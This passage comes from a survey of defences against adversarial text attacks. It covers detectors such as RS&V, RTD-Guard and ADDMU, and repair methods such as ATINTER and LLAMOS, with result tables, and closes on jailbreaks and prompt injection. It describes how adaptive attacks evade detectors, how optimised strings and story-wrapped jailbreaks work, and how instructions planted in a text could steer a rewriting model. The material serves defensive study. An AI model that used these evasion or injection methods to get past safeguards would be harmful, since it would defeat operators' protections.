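An attack program chooses its replacement words to work together, so changing some of them may undo the attack. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) describes a detector based on this idea, called RS&V. It makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each (80% for long film reviews) with random synonyms, leaving the most common words unchanged. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies and flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from the original prediction.

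RS&V resembles SAFER's majority vote, but it checks for disagreement and doesn't provide a certificate. With BERT as the classifier, RS&V had F1 scores of 0.89–0.96 against five synonym attacks on news and 0.95–0.97 on long film reviews. FGWS scored 0.83–0.92 on news and 0.88–0.94 on the reviews.

RS&V has no adjustable score threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of normal texts for which the vote and the prediction disagree. Wang and colleagues show that accuracy on normal texts hardly changes when the voted label replaces the prediction, but the false positive rate can't be worked out from that. If the vote corrects 3% of the labels and makes another 3% wrong, accuracy stays the same while the detector flags at least 6% of normal texts.

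### Words that look replaced

Some language models are already trained on a task that resembles detecting word substitutions. During ELECTRA's training, a smaller model replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to identify the replacements. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained model as it is, without training it on any attacks.

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
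2. RTD-Guard hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The classifier labels the original text x and the masked text x<sup>m</sup>. If c is its label for x, the score is S = (f(x)<sub>c</sub> − f(x<sup>m</sup>)<sub>c</sub>)².
4. RTD-Guard flags the text if S is above 0.09, which means that confidence has moved by more than 30 percentage points.

In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier then switched its label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After masking, it returned to science and technology with 96% confidence, so its confidence in world news had fallen by at least 50 points and S was at least 0.25.

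RTD-Guard runs the classifier only twice per text, while Mosca and colleagues' supervised detector runs it once per word. On 2,444 news items, RTD-Guard took 35 seconds and the older method took 384. Choosing words that look out of place may also avoid some false alarms. Hiding the most influential word in a normal review can change its label, but that word usually fits its sentence, so ELECTRA is unlikely to pick it.

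### How much depends on the attack

The table gives the percentage of attacks each method detects when it flags 10% of normal texts, with BERT as the classifier. The upper rows are averages of Zhu and colleagues' results for news, long film reviews and Yelp reviews. The lower rows come from Yoo and colleagues. "Strict TextFooler" is the version that Morris and colleagues restricted to closer synonyms.

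| Texts | Attack | Perplexity | FGWS | RDE | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and long reviews | TextFooler | 51.1 | 83.9 | 96.1 | 98.4 |
| News and long reviews | PWWS | 45.7 | 89.4 | 87.2 | 97.9 |
| News and long reviews | BAE | 21.5 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 98.3 |
| News and long reviews | Strict TextFooler | 23.3 | 72.1 | 94.3 | 98.8 |
| Short film reviews | TextFooler | 31.7 | 60.8 | 66.1 | – |
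| Short film reviews | PWWS | 29.2 | 79.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Short film reviews | BAE | 22.2 | 34.7 | 48.0 | – |

Perplexity and FGWS did worst on BAE, which picks words to fit the context. FGWS did poorly here even though Yoo and colleagues had tuned its frequency cutoff on held-out examples of each attack.

RTD-Guard has the best averages, but Zhu and colleagues left out the short film reviews in the benchmark they used. The other methods and Mosca and colleagues' detector all did worse on those reviews than on longer texts. Short reviews could be difficult for RTD-Guard too, because five hidden tokens would be nearly a third of a typical 16-word review.

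A false positive rate of 10% is also too high for most uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs, only about 1% of the inputs RTD-Guard flagged would be attacks. Mozes and colleagues also tested FGWS at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. Depending on the attack and the rate, it caught 34–90% of attacks on long reviews and 32–67% on short ones.

Colombo and colleagues tested LAROUSSE on a wider benchmark, STAKEOUT, which has nine attacks, three datasets (news and both kinds of film review) and two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They adjusted each detector to catch 90% of attacks and measured the percentage of normal texts it flagged at that setting. The table gives the results for BERT. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance from the density formula above.

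| Attack | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | LAROUSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues' typos | 74.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| IGA (words) | 53.5 | 72.0 | 60.9 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 38.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 |
| Kuleshov (words) | 65.1 | 67.4 | 47.0 |
| TextBugger (characters) | 46.7 | 51.3 | 32.7 |
| PWWS (words) | 53.7 | 44.3 | 28.6 |
| BAE (words) | 73.0 | 39.3 | 22.9 |
| TextFooler (words) | 48.6 | 34.9 | 18.3 |
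| Strict TextFooler (words) | 70.3 | 27.3 | 7.9 |

LAROUSSE had no examples of any of these attacks, and its false positive rate ranged from 8% to 69% depending on the attack. A detector built without attack labels can therefore still work better against some attacks than others. Perplexity did better than LAROUSSE on DeepWordBug and IGA, and Colombo and colleagues suggest combining several signals.

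LAROUSSE's lead over the Mahalanobis detector depends partly on which layer of the classifier each one uses. Averaged over all attacks on BERT, LAROUSSE's false positive rate was 32.1%. The Mahalanobis detector's was 49.7% with features from the last layer but 32.3% with the classifier's output scores.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Strict TextFooler has fewer synonyms to choose from than TextFooler, yet LAROUSSE detects it more easily, possibly because tight limits leave most successful attacks only just over the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ADDMU* that closeness to this boundary explains much of the success of feature-based detectors.

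Most attack programs stop as soon as the label changes, so the classifier is usually unsure of the new label. Yin and colleagues compared the attacks that RDE caught with those it missed. The two most likely labels had similar probabilities in the caught attacks, while the classifier was much more confident in the missed ones. RDE was therefore largely detecting low confidence, which is common in attacks that stop early but not essential to an attack.

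An attacker can easily remove this clue by continuing the search. Yin and colleagues made the attack continue until the model gave the wrong label a probability of at least 90%, or 70% on a dataset of sentence pairs. In one text, an ordinary attack replaced "rock" with "trembles" and stopped when the model was 57% confident in the wrong label. The longer attack also replaced "still" with "again", and the model's confidence reached 95%.

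On short film reviews, TextFooler's average number of queries rose only from 95 to 108, and its success rate hardly changed. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated how well these and other attacks preserved a review's meaning, giving the ordinary versions an average of 3.96 and the longer versions 3.90.

The table gives the percentage of attacks detected at a 10% false positive rate, first for ordinary attacks and then for those that continued past the classifier's decision boundary. The "Confidence" detector flags a text when the classifier's top probability is low. DIST compares a text's distances from the nearest training texts under each label. ADDMU is Yin and colleagues' own detector.

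| Texts and attack | Confidence | RDE | DIST | ADDMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, TextFooler | 64.0 / 31.2 | 62.9 / 31.9 | 64.0 / 20.7 | 67.1 / 62.0 |
| Short film reviews, BAE | 45.1 / 12.8 | 44.2 / 19.5 | 44.9 / 17.7 | 45.9 / 51.4 |
| News, TextFooler | 95.2 / 82.0 | 96.0 / 71.9 | 94.5 / 66.6 | 99.2 / 97.5 |
| News, typos | 75.7 / 49.4 | 77.4 / 59.5 | 77.8 / 55.1 | 96.7 / 80.4 |
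| Yelp, TextFooler | 73.9 / 66.0 | 72.0 / 31.5 | 73.8 / 54.8 | 78.7 / 72.8 |
| Yelp, BAE | 68.3 / 69.1 | 65.2 / 66.4 | 68.0 / 69.7 | 72.5 / 76.3 |
| Sentence pairs, TextFooler | 56.7 / 26.8 | 46.3 / 43.1 | 37.2 / 27.2 | 68.9 / 53.6 |

On ordinary attacks, RDE and DIST rarely did better than the confidence check, which supports the diagnosis. Continuing the attack cut RDE's detection rate by about half or more in three of the seven rows. Perplexity and FGWS mostly stayed effective, because an attack that changes more words doesn't become more fluent. On short film reviews, perplexity's detection rate against TextFooler rose from 31.2% to 41.9%.

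In the first row of the table, RDE had an F1 of 0.45 and an AUC of 0.815 on the continued attacks, which is much weaker than before but clearly better than chance. Yin and colleagues describe RDE and DIST as worse than random guessing on these attacks because their F1 scores fell below 0.50 in several tests, but 0.50 is the score of a detector that flags half of all texts at random. A random detector that flags only 10% of normal texts would also catch 10% of attacks, for an F1 of 0.17 on a balanced test set. RDE fell to chance in a separate test on an older kind of network, where its F1 was 0.156 even against ordinary TextFooler attacks.

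Yoo and colleagues had already tried continued attacks, and reported that RDE's AUC fell by only about 3–6 points on long film reviews. The two studies' results are closer than they appear, because in the first row of the table the detection rate fell by half when AUC fell by only 5 points. Yoo and colleagues recovered 1–3 points of AUC by using 80 attacked texts to adjust the classifier's features, but the detector then depends on attack examples.

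### How ADDMU responds

A classifier can be confident in an answer that is easily disturbed. ADDMU tests for this by disturbing the classifier and the text separately.

**Model uncertainty** comes from running the classifier ten times on the same text, with a random 20% of its internal units switched off each time. If p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of label i in run j, p̄<sub>i</sub> is its average over N runs and there are C labels, then

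MU(x) = (1/C) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> (p<sub>ij</sub> − p̄<sub>i</sub>)²

**Data uncertainty** comes from leaving the classifier alone and hiding random words. ADDMU makes 100 copies of a text, with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words hidden. If p<sub>y</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that copy x<sub>i</sub> receives the label predicted for the full text, and M is the number of copies, then

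DU(x) = (1/M) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>y</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>))

ADDMU then compares both values with those of normal texts. Let q<sub>m</sub> be the share of normal texts with at least as much model uncertainty, and q<sub>d</sub> the share with at least as much data uncertainty. The final score is q<sub>m</sub> × q<sub>d</sub>, and ADDMU flags texts that score low.

Suppose that q<sub>m</sub> is 0.15 and q<sub>d</sub> is 0.12. Both are above 0.10, so neither would be enough to flag the text by itself at a 10% false positive rate. Their product is 0.018. If the two kinds of uncertainty were independent in normal texts, a threshold of about 0.02 on the product would flag 10% of those texts, so ADDMU would flag this one.

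ADDMU had the highest detection rate in every row of the table, and its average AUC was 3.6 points above earlier methods on ordinary attacks and 6.0 points above them on continued ones. But it still lost 15 points on sentence pairs, and it needs more than 100 runs of the classifier per text. Yin and colleagues chose its settings using 100 attacked texts per dataset, so ADDMU too relies on some attack examples.

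Some of ADDMU's misses may not be real misses, because the attack had changed the text's meaning. Crowdworkers relabelled short film reviews that BAE had altered. They judged that 60% of the attacks ADDMU missed had changed the review's sentiment, compared with 14% of those it caught. One attack that changed the sentiment replaced "bright" with "bad".

RTD-Guard also assumes that attacks often lie just past the boundary, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test continued attacks. Against them, hiding five tokens might leave enough altered words to keep the wrong label. However, ADDMU's data uncertainty also relies on hiding words, and it held up well except on sentence pairs.

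### Attackers who know the signal

These unsupervised detectors keep measuring the same signals when attacks change, and an attacker who knows which signal a detector uses can try to avoid changing it. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite a study in which attacks designed for this purpose evaded all ten image detectors tested. Supporters of unsupervised detection still often argue that its design lets it handle new attacks, and Zhu and colleagues call RTD-Guard "future-proof".

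Wang and colleagues tested this for FGWS and RS&V by letting attacks query the detector as well as the classifier. For a simple network that labelled news items, accuracy after a PWWS attack was 37.1% with no defence and 75.8% when FGWS corrected the flagged texts. When the attack could query FGWS too, accuracy fell to 45.4%. The attacker probably succeeded by choosing common words, which FGWS doesn't replace. Mozes and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that attacks became much weaker when they could use only words as common as the originals. But an attacker only needs to choose words above FGWS's frequency cutoff, even if they are less common than the originals.

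RS&V lost much less, with accuracy falling from 85.1% to 81.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that its randomness makes the attacker's search harder. That may be only part of the reason, since their results barely change once there are ten or more votes. RS&V returns the voted label whether or not it flags the text, so an attacker has to fool the vote. Changes that work only in one exact wording won't do that. The attacks tested were standard ones, and one designed for random defences might do better.

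Yoo and colleagues found that an attacker with full access to the classifier can evade RDE by searching directly for high-density texts. Those texts had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less of the original meaning, so a second detector or a human reader might notice them. Combining detectors could therefore help, but each added detector brings its own false alarms.

### Unusual but harmless text

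All of these detectors treat some kind of strangeness as evidence of an attack, so they can also flag harmless but unfamiliar text, such as a contract checked by a detector built on film reviews. Zhu and colleagues note that the words ELECTRA rates as least natural in a normal sentence are often names and rare terms. The name of a politician or company may determine the topic of a news item, so hiding it could change the label. RTD-Guard also needs a version of ELECTRA trained in the language of the text.

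None of the experiments in this section set a threshold on one kind of text and then measured false positives on another. Most fixed the false positive rate at 10% separately for each dataset, which hides any change in that rate between datasets. When LAROUSSE detected 90% of attacks, its average false positive rate was 14.5% on long film reviews, 39.8% on news and 42.8% on short reviews. Colombo and colleagues had fitted it to each dataset's own training texts, so these figures show that some datasets are harder than others but don't measure how a detector performs when it is moved from one dataset to another.

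In the two-feature example, a density threshold of 0.10 flags 10% of the reviews it was set on. If texts from a new source had the same average features but spread twice as far from that average in every direction, the same threshold would flag 56% of them, even if none were attacks. Real texts may shift less, but Tehabsim and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they moved jailbreak detectors, including a perplexity filter, from curated prompts to real conversations.

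Even within one dataset, the choice of normal texts affects the false positive rate. When Colombo and colleagues drew different random samples of normal long film reviews, the rate for some attacks varied by more than 30 percentage points. A threshold based on one small sample may therefore be very inaccurate.

As with jailbreak detectors, an operator can reset the threshold using a large sample of recent ordinary text, though the detector will then miss more attacks. If that sample already contains many undetected attacks, the operator will set a threshold that lets them through.

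## Restoring altered text before classification

When a detector flags a text, the operator no longer trusts the classifier's label but has no better one. Blocking the text is simple, but *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this punishes people whose normal texts the detector flags by mistake. Restoration rewrites the text and classifies it again. The new version has to keep the meaning and get the correct label, but it doesn't have to match the original word for word, since the operator has never seen the original.

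### One news item through three steps

The news item in which an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" shows how restoration works and where it can fail.

1. **Detection.** RTD-Guard flagged the item because hiding its oddest words changed the label. If it had missed the attack, the wrong label would have stood. A false alarm would have sent a normal text for rewriting.
2. **Rewriting.** Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, gave the same altered item to the language model GPT-3.5. It moved the police force to the front of the sentence but kept the phrase "hoax battalion leiter". A rewriter can leave the attack in place, as here, or change what the text means.
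3. **Reclassification.** The classifier labelled the new version science and technology, which is correct, with 98.4% confidence. It could still have been wrong, because it also misclassifies about 5% of normal news items.

A rewritten text can receive the correct label even if its meaning has changed. Another item in the same study originally reported that consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. After the attack and the rewrite, it reported that prices fell because of a significant increase in energy costs. The classifier labelled this version "business" with 99.9% confidence, so the rewrite counts as a success.

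Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of normal texts. The classifier is right on 95% of normal texts without rewriting. After rewriting, it is right on 85% of attacked texts and 90% of normal ones. If every missed attack succeeds, accuracy on attacked texts is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. Accuracy on normal texts falls only from 95% to 94.5%, whereas blocking flagged texts would reject 10% of normal ones. Restoration can therefore tolerate more false alarms than blocking can, as long as rewriting does little harm to normal text.

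### Rewriters trained on attacked text

The most direct way to build a rewriter is to show it attacked texts together with their originals. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, ran TextFooler on their training texts and kept every intermediate version, because each replacement lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. If the attack turned x into x₁, then x₂ and so on up to x<sub>k</sub>, they trained a language model T so that

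T(x<sub>i</sub>) = x for every i, and T(x) = x

The second condition teaches the model to leave normal text alone, so the system, ATINTER, needs no detector and runs on every input. The table gives the percentage of attacks that fail against BERT, first without the rewriter and then with it.

| Attack | Short film reviews | News | Average gain over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (used in training) | 4.8 / 24.0 | 18.2 / 73.0 | 24.9 points |
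| PWWS | 13.4 / 22.9 | 43.2 / 63.9 | 11.6 points |
| TextBugger | 31.3 / 40.5 | 47.7 / 63.9 | 9.8 points |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6 / 25.3 | 38.9 / 49.7 | 8.3 points |
| BAE | 33.9 / 34.2 | 84.8 / 87.3 | 1.0 point |

Accuracy on normal text fell by at most half a point on any dataset. But the gain against unseen attacks was less than half the gain against TextFooler, and there was almost no gain against BAE. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because BAE chooses its words with BERT, while TextFooler takes them from a table of embeddings.

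The rewriter was also less effective on new data. One trained on film reviews raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks on news from 18.2% to 30.8%, less than a quarter of the gain from training on news. On a dataset of sentence pairs, it raised the share from 1.1% to 2.8%. On a different collection of film reviews, however, 29.3% of attacks failed, against 21.1% with a rewriter trained on that collection, probably because the first rewriter was trained on more than six times as many texts.

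A larger rewriter also made more attacks fail. On short film reviews, the average share of failed attacks across all five programs rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter model to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Performance on normal text fell by no more than 0.4 points.

### Attacking the text a second time

RAPID, from Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, needs attacked texts for its detector but not for its repairs.

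1. Train one model both to classify texts and to detect attacks, using normal texts and texts altered by PWWS, TextFooler and BAE.
2. When the model flags a text, run PWWS against it until the classifier gives up its current label.
3. Make three such versions and use the label of the one whose features are most similar to the others'.

The idea is that a successful attack usually leaves a text just over the decision boundary, so another small change can move it back. In Yang and Li's example, an attack changed "exploration" to "investigation" in a film review. The repair kept "investigation" and introduced the word "interesting".

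With BERT, accuracy on normal text was 94.3% for news and 91.7% for short film reviews, and the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of normal texts. The table gives accuracy under attack and then after repair. The last four attacks were not in the training data. PSO searches for combinations of synonyms, and CLARE uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words.

| Attack | News | Short film reviews |
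|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 32.1% / 92.4% | 23.4% / 89.9% |
| TextFooler | 50.5% / 92.1% | 16.2% / 89.7% |
| BAE | 74.8% / 93.6% | 35.2% / 89.8% |
| IGA (unseen) | 26.9% / 92.3% | 18.4% / 87.7% |
| PSO (unseen) | 14.8% / 90.4% | 8.0% / 82.6% |
| DeepWordBug (unseen) | 45.5% / 89.3% | 30.7% / 81.9% |
| CLARE (unseen) | 8.5% / 64.8% | 2.6% / 65.3% |

CLARE did the most damage because the detector caught only about 63% of its texts. Against the other unseen attacks, RAPID lost little.

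These figures are far higher than ATINTER's, but they come from an easier test. Yang and Li repaired texts that had already fooled an undefended classifier, whereas Gupta and colleagues let each attack query the rewriter and classifier together and try new words without limit. Yoo and Qi's adversarially trained model also resisted stored attacks far better than fresh ones.

The results on film reviews also depend heavily on there being only two labels. The second attack stops when the label changes, so a flagged "positive" review becomes "negative". This automatically corrects the label if the first attack succeeded, but makes it wrong if the detector flagged a normal review that was correctly classified. News is a better test because it has four topics. RAPID gave the correct topic to about 96% of the attacked news texts it detected, so the second attack does tend to restore the original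 label.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the model's training rather than from repair. The detector caught only 58% of the news items altered by BAE, yet final accuracy on them was almost as high as on normal news. The model had also been trained to classify attacked texts correctly, so it may have correctly classified many of the altered items it failed to detect.

### Repair by disagreement and voting

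Dong and colleagues used no attacked texts to build their system. It needs two classifiers of different designs trained for the same task. If p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the probabilities that they give label i, their disagreement is

D = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>)

The system flags a text if the two labels differ or if D is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using ordinary texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly and incorrectly. In one example, an attack translated a favourable film review into another language and back, and both classifiers then called it negative, with probabilities of 96.6% and 68.1%. The labels agreed, but D was 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the system flagged the review.

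To repair a flagged text, the system generates variants, discards any that it would flag, and takes a vote over the labels of the rest. RS&V's detector also takes a vote, over versions of the text with random synonyms, but here the number of votes depends on how well they agree. In the main experiments, six unanimous votes are enough to accept a label, and each vote against it requires another five or six in favour. With stricter settings, one news headline took 627 attempts.

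Dong and colleagues compared three ways of making variants. The table gives the percentage of attacked texts classified correctly, averaged over two older kinds of network, three datasets and three attacks.

| Variants | Correct after repair | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 53% | 59 seconds |
| Synonyms chosen to reduce disagreement | 54% | 1 second |
| Translation into another language and back | 77% | 122 seconds |

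Two spelling correctors repaired 18% and 35% of the altered texts. Voting works only if most of the variants get the correct label. For news items altered by TextFooler, only 38–40% of the random-synonym variants got the correct label, and the system repaired about the same share of those items. Variants made by translation got the correct label at least 76% of the time for every combination tested. In a separate test where the attacks targeted a third classifier outside the pair, the repair rate averaged 56%.

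The detector raises many false alarms. Dong and colleagues report that 21–26% of the texts it flagged were normal, a figure they call the false positive rate. On their balanced test set, this means the detector flagged roughly 22–29% of normal texts. They also report that 81–85% of wrongly flagged news items had the correct label after repair, which would limit the harm. This is hard to reconcile with their published algorithm, which rules out in advance any label that both classifiers gave a flagged text, even if the label was correct.

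The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. They modified TextBugger to keep D low, and it evaded the pair of classifiers on 2% of news items and 26% of short film reviews, compared with 64% and 77% for attacks on a single classifier. The results are encouraging for a defence built without attack examples, but they cover only one adapted attack.

### Asking a language model to clean the text

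*Mask-and-fill purification*, an earlier method that also needs no attack examples, hides words in several copies of a text and has a model like BERT fill the gaps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats it as the forerunner of methods that add noise to a text and remove it in many steps. Against the TextFooler attack on news texts, mask-and-fill raised BERT's accuracy from 19.4% to 34.9%. On unaltered news texts, it lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.6%.

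Moraffah and colleagues replaced the gap-filling with a prompt to GPT-3.5 and reached 81.3% accuracy on attacked news. On long film reviews, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 73.5%. But in their full prompt, they told GPT-3.5 that an attack had altered the sentence and gave it both the classifier's wrong label and the correct one. A system in real use doesn't have the correct label, because that is what the classifier is meant to find. The researchers also tried two other prompts on news.

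| Prompt to GPT-3.5 | Accuracy on attacked news |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with the correct label | 81.3% |
| Without the instruction to write for the correct label | 78.0% |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 52.7% |

Moraffah and colleagues conclude from the second row that the method works almost as well without the correct label. The third row is the fairest measure of what rewriting achieves without information about the task or the attack. It is a large improvement on 19.4%, but nearly half the items are still misclassified. All three rows use stored attacks on an undefended classifier. The study reports the classifier's accuracy on normal news, 95.1%, but not its accuracy after GPT-3.5 has rewritten normal news, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

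In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) had a language model rewrite texts without giving it the correct label. They described the classification task in the prompt, warned that some sentences may have been attacked, and asked the model to leave normal ones unchanged. They also suggested repairs such as correcting spelling and removing stray symbols. They used the system, LLAMOS, to protect a GPT-3.5 classifier against PromptAttack, in which a language model makes nine kinds of small change. Accuracy on short film reviews was 97.7% before the attacks, 43.0% under them and 82.5% after cleaning. The averages over six tasks were about 76%, 44% and 70%. This study also does not report accuracy on normal texts after cleaning.

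LLAMOS failed on some very simple attacks. When an attack added a sad-face symbol after "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie", the rewriter left it in and the classifier labelled the review negative. The researchers then added a hint about that type of attack to the prompt. Accuracy rose from 89.1% to 97.7% against the attack, and from 66.4% to 92.2% against a stronger version. Such hints are an easy way to adapt to new attacks, as Lin and colleagues say, but somebody has to identify the attack first, so LLAMOS with the hint is no longer a defence against unseen attacks.

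Cleaning a text once doesn't make it any harder to attack again. When an attacking model altered the cleaned texts again, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 56.3%, recovered to 84.4% after another cleaning, and fell to 43.5% after the next attack. After five rounds, it was 90.6% following the cleaning and 28.1% following the attack.

A newer model has not clearly done better. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons in writing before it answers, to check each text for suspicious letters, words, structure and meaning. On short film reviews, this reduced the success rate of one version of PromptAttack from 56.0% to 40.9%, whereas LLAMOS had reduced it from the same starting rate to 23.8%. LLAMOS may have done better because its prompt describes the task, while ExplainableGuard's checks are general, but the studies may also differ in other ways. On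 long film reviews, ExplainableGuard reduced the rate only from 38.7% to 30.1%.

One of DeepSeek-Reasoner's successful repairs shows how much freedom such a rewriter has. A long review praised a sad and touching film, complained about the ending, and concluded, "except for that, I hate the movie". The model changed "hate" to "love" because the rest of the review was favourable. The guess was right, but the model would presumably make the same change to a mostly kind review by someone who really did hate the film.

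### What the weaker classifier adds

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) notes that language models can classify texts accurately without training for the task. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 labelled 97.7% of normal short reviews correctly, while the BERT classifier that ATINTER protected got 92.4% right on the same kind of review. Moraffah and colleagues' method should therefore be compared with asking GPT-3.5 to label the attacked text directly. They don't report that test, so it isn't clear how much of the 81.3% comes from removing the attack.

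The rewriter may also be classifying the text without being asked to. To write a sentence that will count as business news, GPT-3.5 has to identify the topic as business. It can then use wording typical of business news, which is all BERT has to recognise. If GPT-3.5 would have labelled the item correctly on its own, passing the rewrite through BERT adds a delay and another chance of error.

An operator may still have reasons to keep the smaller classifier. It can handle ordinary traffic with less compute and leave only flagged texts to the language model, though this brings back the detector's errors. It may also have learned, from thousands of labelled cases, company rules that would be difficult to describe in a prompt. Language models are also vulnerable to attack when they classify directly. PromptAttack cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on short reviews by more than half. An operator needs to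 compare direct labelling with rewriting under the same attacks, and current models are so much stronger than GPT-3.5 that the old results are a poor guide to either.

A prompted rewriter also gives attackers a new target. Its prompt includes the suspect text, so an attacker could put instructions in that text, such as an order to return it unchanged. None of these experiments tested that attack.

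### Cleaning the representation instead

A defence can also leave the words unchanged and alter the numbers the classifier computes from them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, do this with a module called PuRe, which needs neither attack examples nor a detector.

BERT's last layer gives a list of numbers for each token. PuRe stacks these lists into a matrix X, with one row per token, and finds the direction v₁ that accounts for the largest part of them. It then subtracts that part from every token:

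X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁<sup>T</sup>

Suppose a text has two tokens with the lists (3, 1) and (3, −1). Removing the dominant direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the difference between the tokens remains. PuRe then combines the tokens into one representation of the text, weighting some more than others. The classifier has to be trained with the module in place, but the training is otherwise ordinary.

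Wang and colleagues argue that common words tend to align with the dominant direction, and that attackers can exploit this predictable direction to push a text over the decision boundary. The table compares ordinary BERT with PuRe. Accuracy under attack is the average for TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, each rerun against the defended model.

| Dataset | Normal text, BERT / PuRe | Under attack, BERT / PuRe |
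|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.1% / 90.9% | 16.8% / 37.9% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 85.6% / 85.6% | 14.5% / 32.5% |
| Customer reviews | 92.3% / 88.8% | 17.1% / 42.9% |
| Subjective or objective | 97.4% / 96.8% | 43.5% / 73.9% |
| Paraphrase or not | 84.4% / 82.2% | 3.3% / 17.4% |
| Relation between sentences | 86.9% / 84.3% | 24.1% / 38.9% |

PuRe improves accuracy under attack on every dataset, but lowers accuracy on normal text by up to 3.5 points. It adds about 10% to the time the model takes to classify a text. Even with PuRe, the model misclassifies most attacked texts on five of the six datasets.

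Removing the dominant direction explains only part of PuRe's robustness. On SST-2, ordinary BERT kept 6.3% accuracy under TextFooler. Removal alone raised this to 10.3%, the new way of combining tokens alone raised it to 16.1%, and the two together raised it to 30.4%. PuRe also estimates the dominant direction with a fast randomised method. With an exact calculation instead, accuracy under TextFooler was 24.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes attacks harder to construct, so some of the measured robustness may come from disrupting the attacker's search. An attack designed for random defences could partly overcome this.

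The benefit was much smaller on Qwen2.5, a newer type of language model that generates text from left to right. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing one direction did nothing against the other two attacks. The researchers tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters and only attacks published before 2021. They also trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so the experiments don't show how well the defence works when the ordinary text comes from a different dataset.

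DiffuseDef, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes as the most explicit diffusion-based defence for text, works at the same point in the classifier. It adds random noise to the text's representation, removes noise in several steps with a trained model, and averages the results of several runs.

### When the attack is the meaning

Restoration assumes that behind the altered text there is a normal one that deserves a different label, which is not always true. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an attack inserted "not" into "it's a charming and often affecting journey" and added a meaningless username. LLAMOS deleted the username but kept "not", and the classifier labelled the result "negative". The researchers count this as a failure, but the label is correct for the sentence LLAMOS received, which gives no sign that its author meant the opposite.

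Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DiffTextPure, which randomly corrupts a prompt and has a denoising model rebuild a likely text from what is left. When given a request for an anonymous death threat followed by an optimised string of tokens, DiffTextPure removed the string and restored the plain request. That request is still harmful, so the defence works only if the language model refuses such requests when they come without the string.

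A fluent jailbreak has no separate adversarial string to remove. If someone wraps a harmful request in a story, a rewrite can remove the request only by changing what the user asked for. DiffTextPure can do this, because harmful requests are rare in its denoising model's training data and the model may rebuild one as something less harmful. That can prevent harm, but it could also change a legitimate request on an unusual subject. Semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing, which also rewrite the prompt, brought no consistent improvement in Pratap and colleagues' 2026 tests with fluent jailbreaks.

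Prompt injections are a partial exception because, although the planted instruction has no innocent version, deleting it would restore the original web page or email. But first the rewriter has to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the page owner's, such as "click here to confirm your order".

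## Updating detectors as attacks change

In most of the tests so far, the defence stayed fixed while the attack changed. In practice, an operator who finds a new jailbreak can label some examples and retrain the detector, much as antivirus companies update their products. If retraining is quick and cheap, a new attack is missing from the training data only briefly. Retraining is probably the best answer to the criticism of supervised defences, and large companies already rely on it. Anthropic expects people to discover new jailbreaks and plans to keep improving its defences in response. OpenAI retrained the model behind its browser agent after its own automated testing found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection (Fortune, 2025).

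Montasser and colleagues' guarantee for live interaction covers a similar arrangement, but it holds only if the defender notices every successful attack and labels it correctly, and labelling is the most expensive step in real traffic.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how fast a detector goes out of date. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, all dated between February and December 2023.

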